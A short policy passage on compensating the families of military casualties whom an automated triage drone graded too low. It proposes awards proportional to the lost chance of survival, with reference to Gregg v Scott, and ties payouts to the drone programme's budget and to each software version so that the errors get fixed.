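An army could create a no-fault fund that pays when a later examination shows that the machine graded a casualty too low and that the mistake delayed care. Payments could be proportional to the lost chance of survival, which would avoid the problem in *Gregg v Scott*. A family whose relative lost a 45 per cent chance would receive 45 per cent of a full award. The lost chance would be difficult to estimate, especially if nobody recovered the body, so a simple scale might be fairer than a precise-looking number.

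Paying compensation could become easier than fixing the software. To reduce that risk, the procuring authority could pay awards from the drone programme's own budget and publish the number of awards for each software version. If claims kept involving hidden abdominal bleeding that the drones had missed, the people able to fix the software would have both the evidence and a financial reason to do so.
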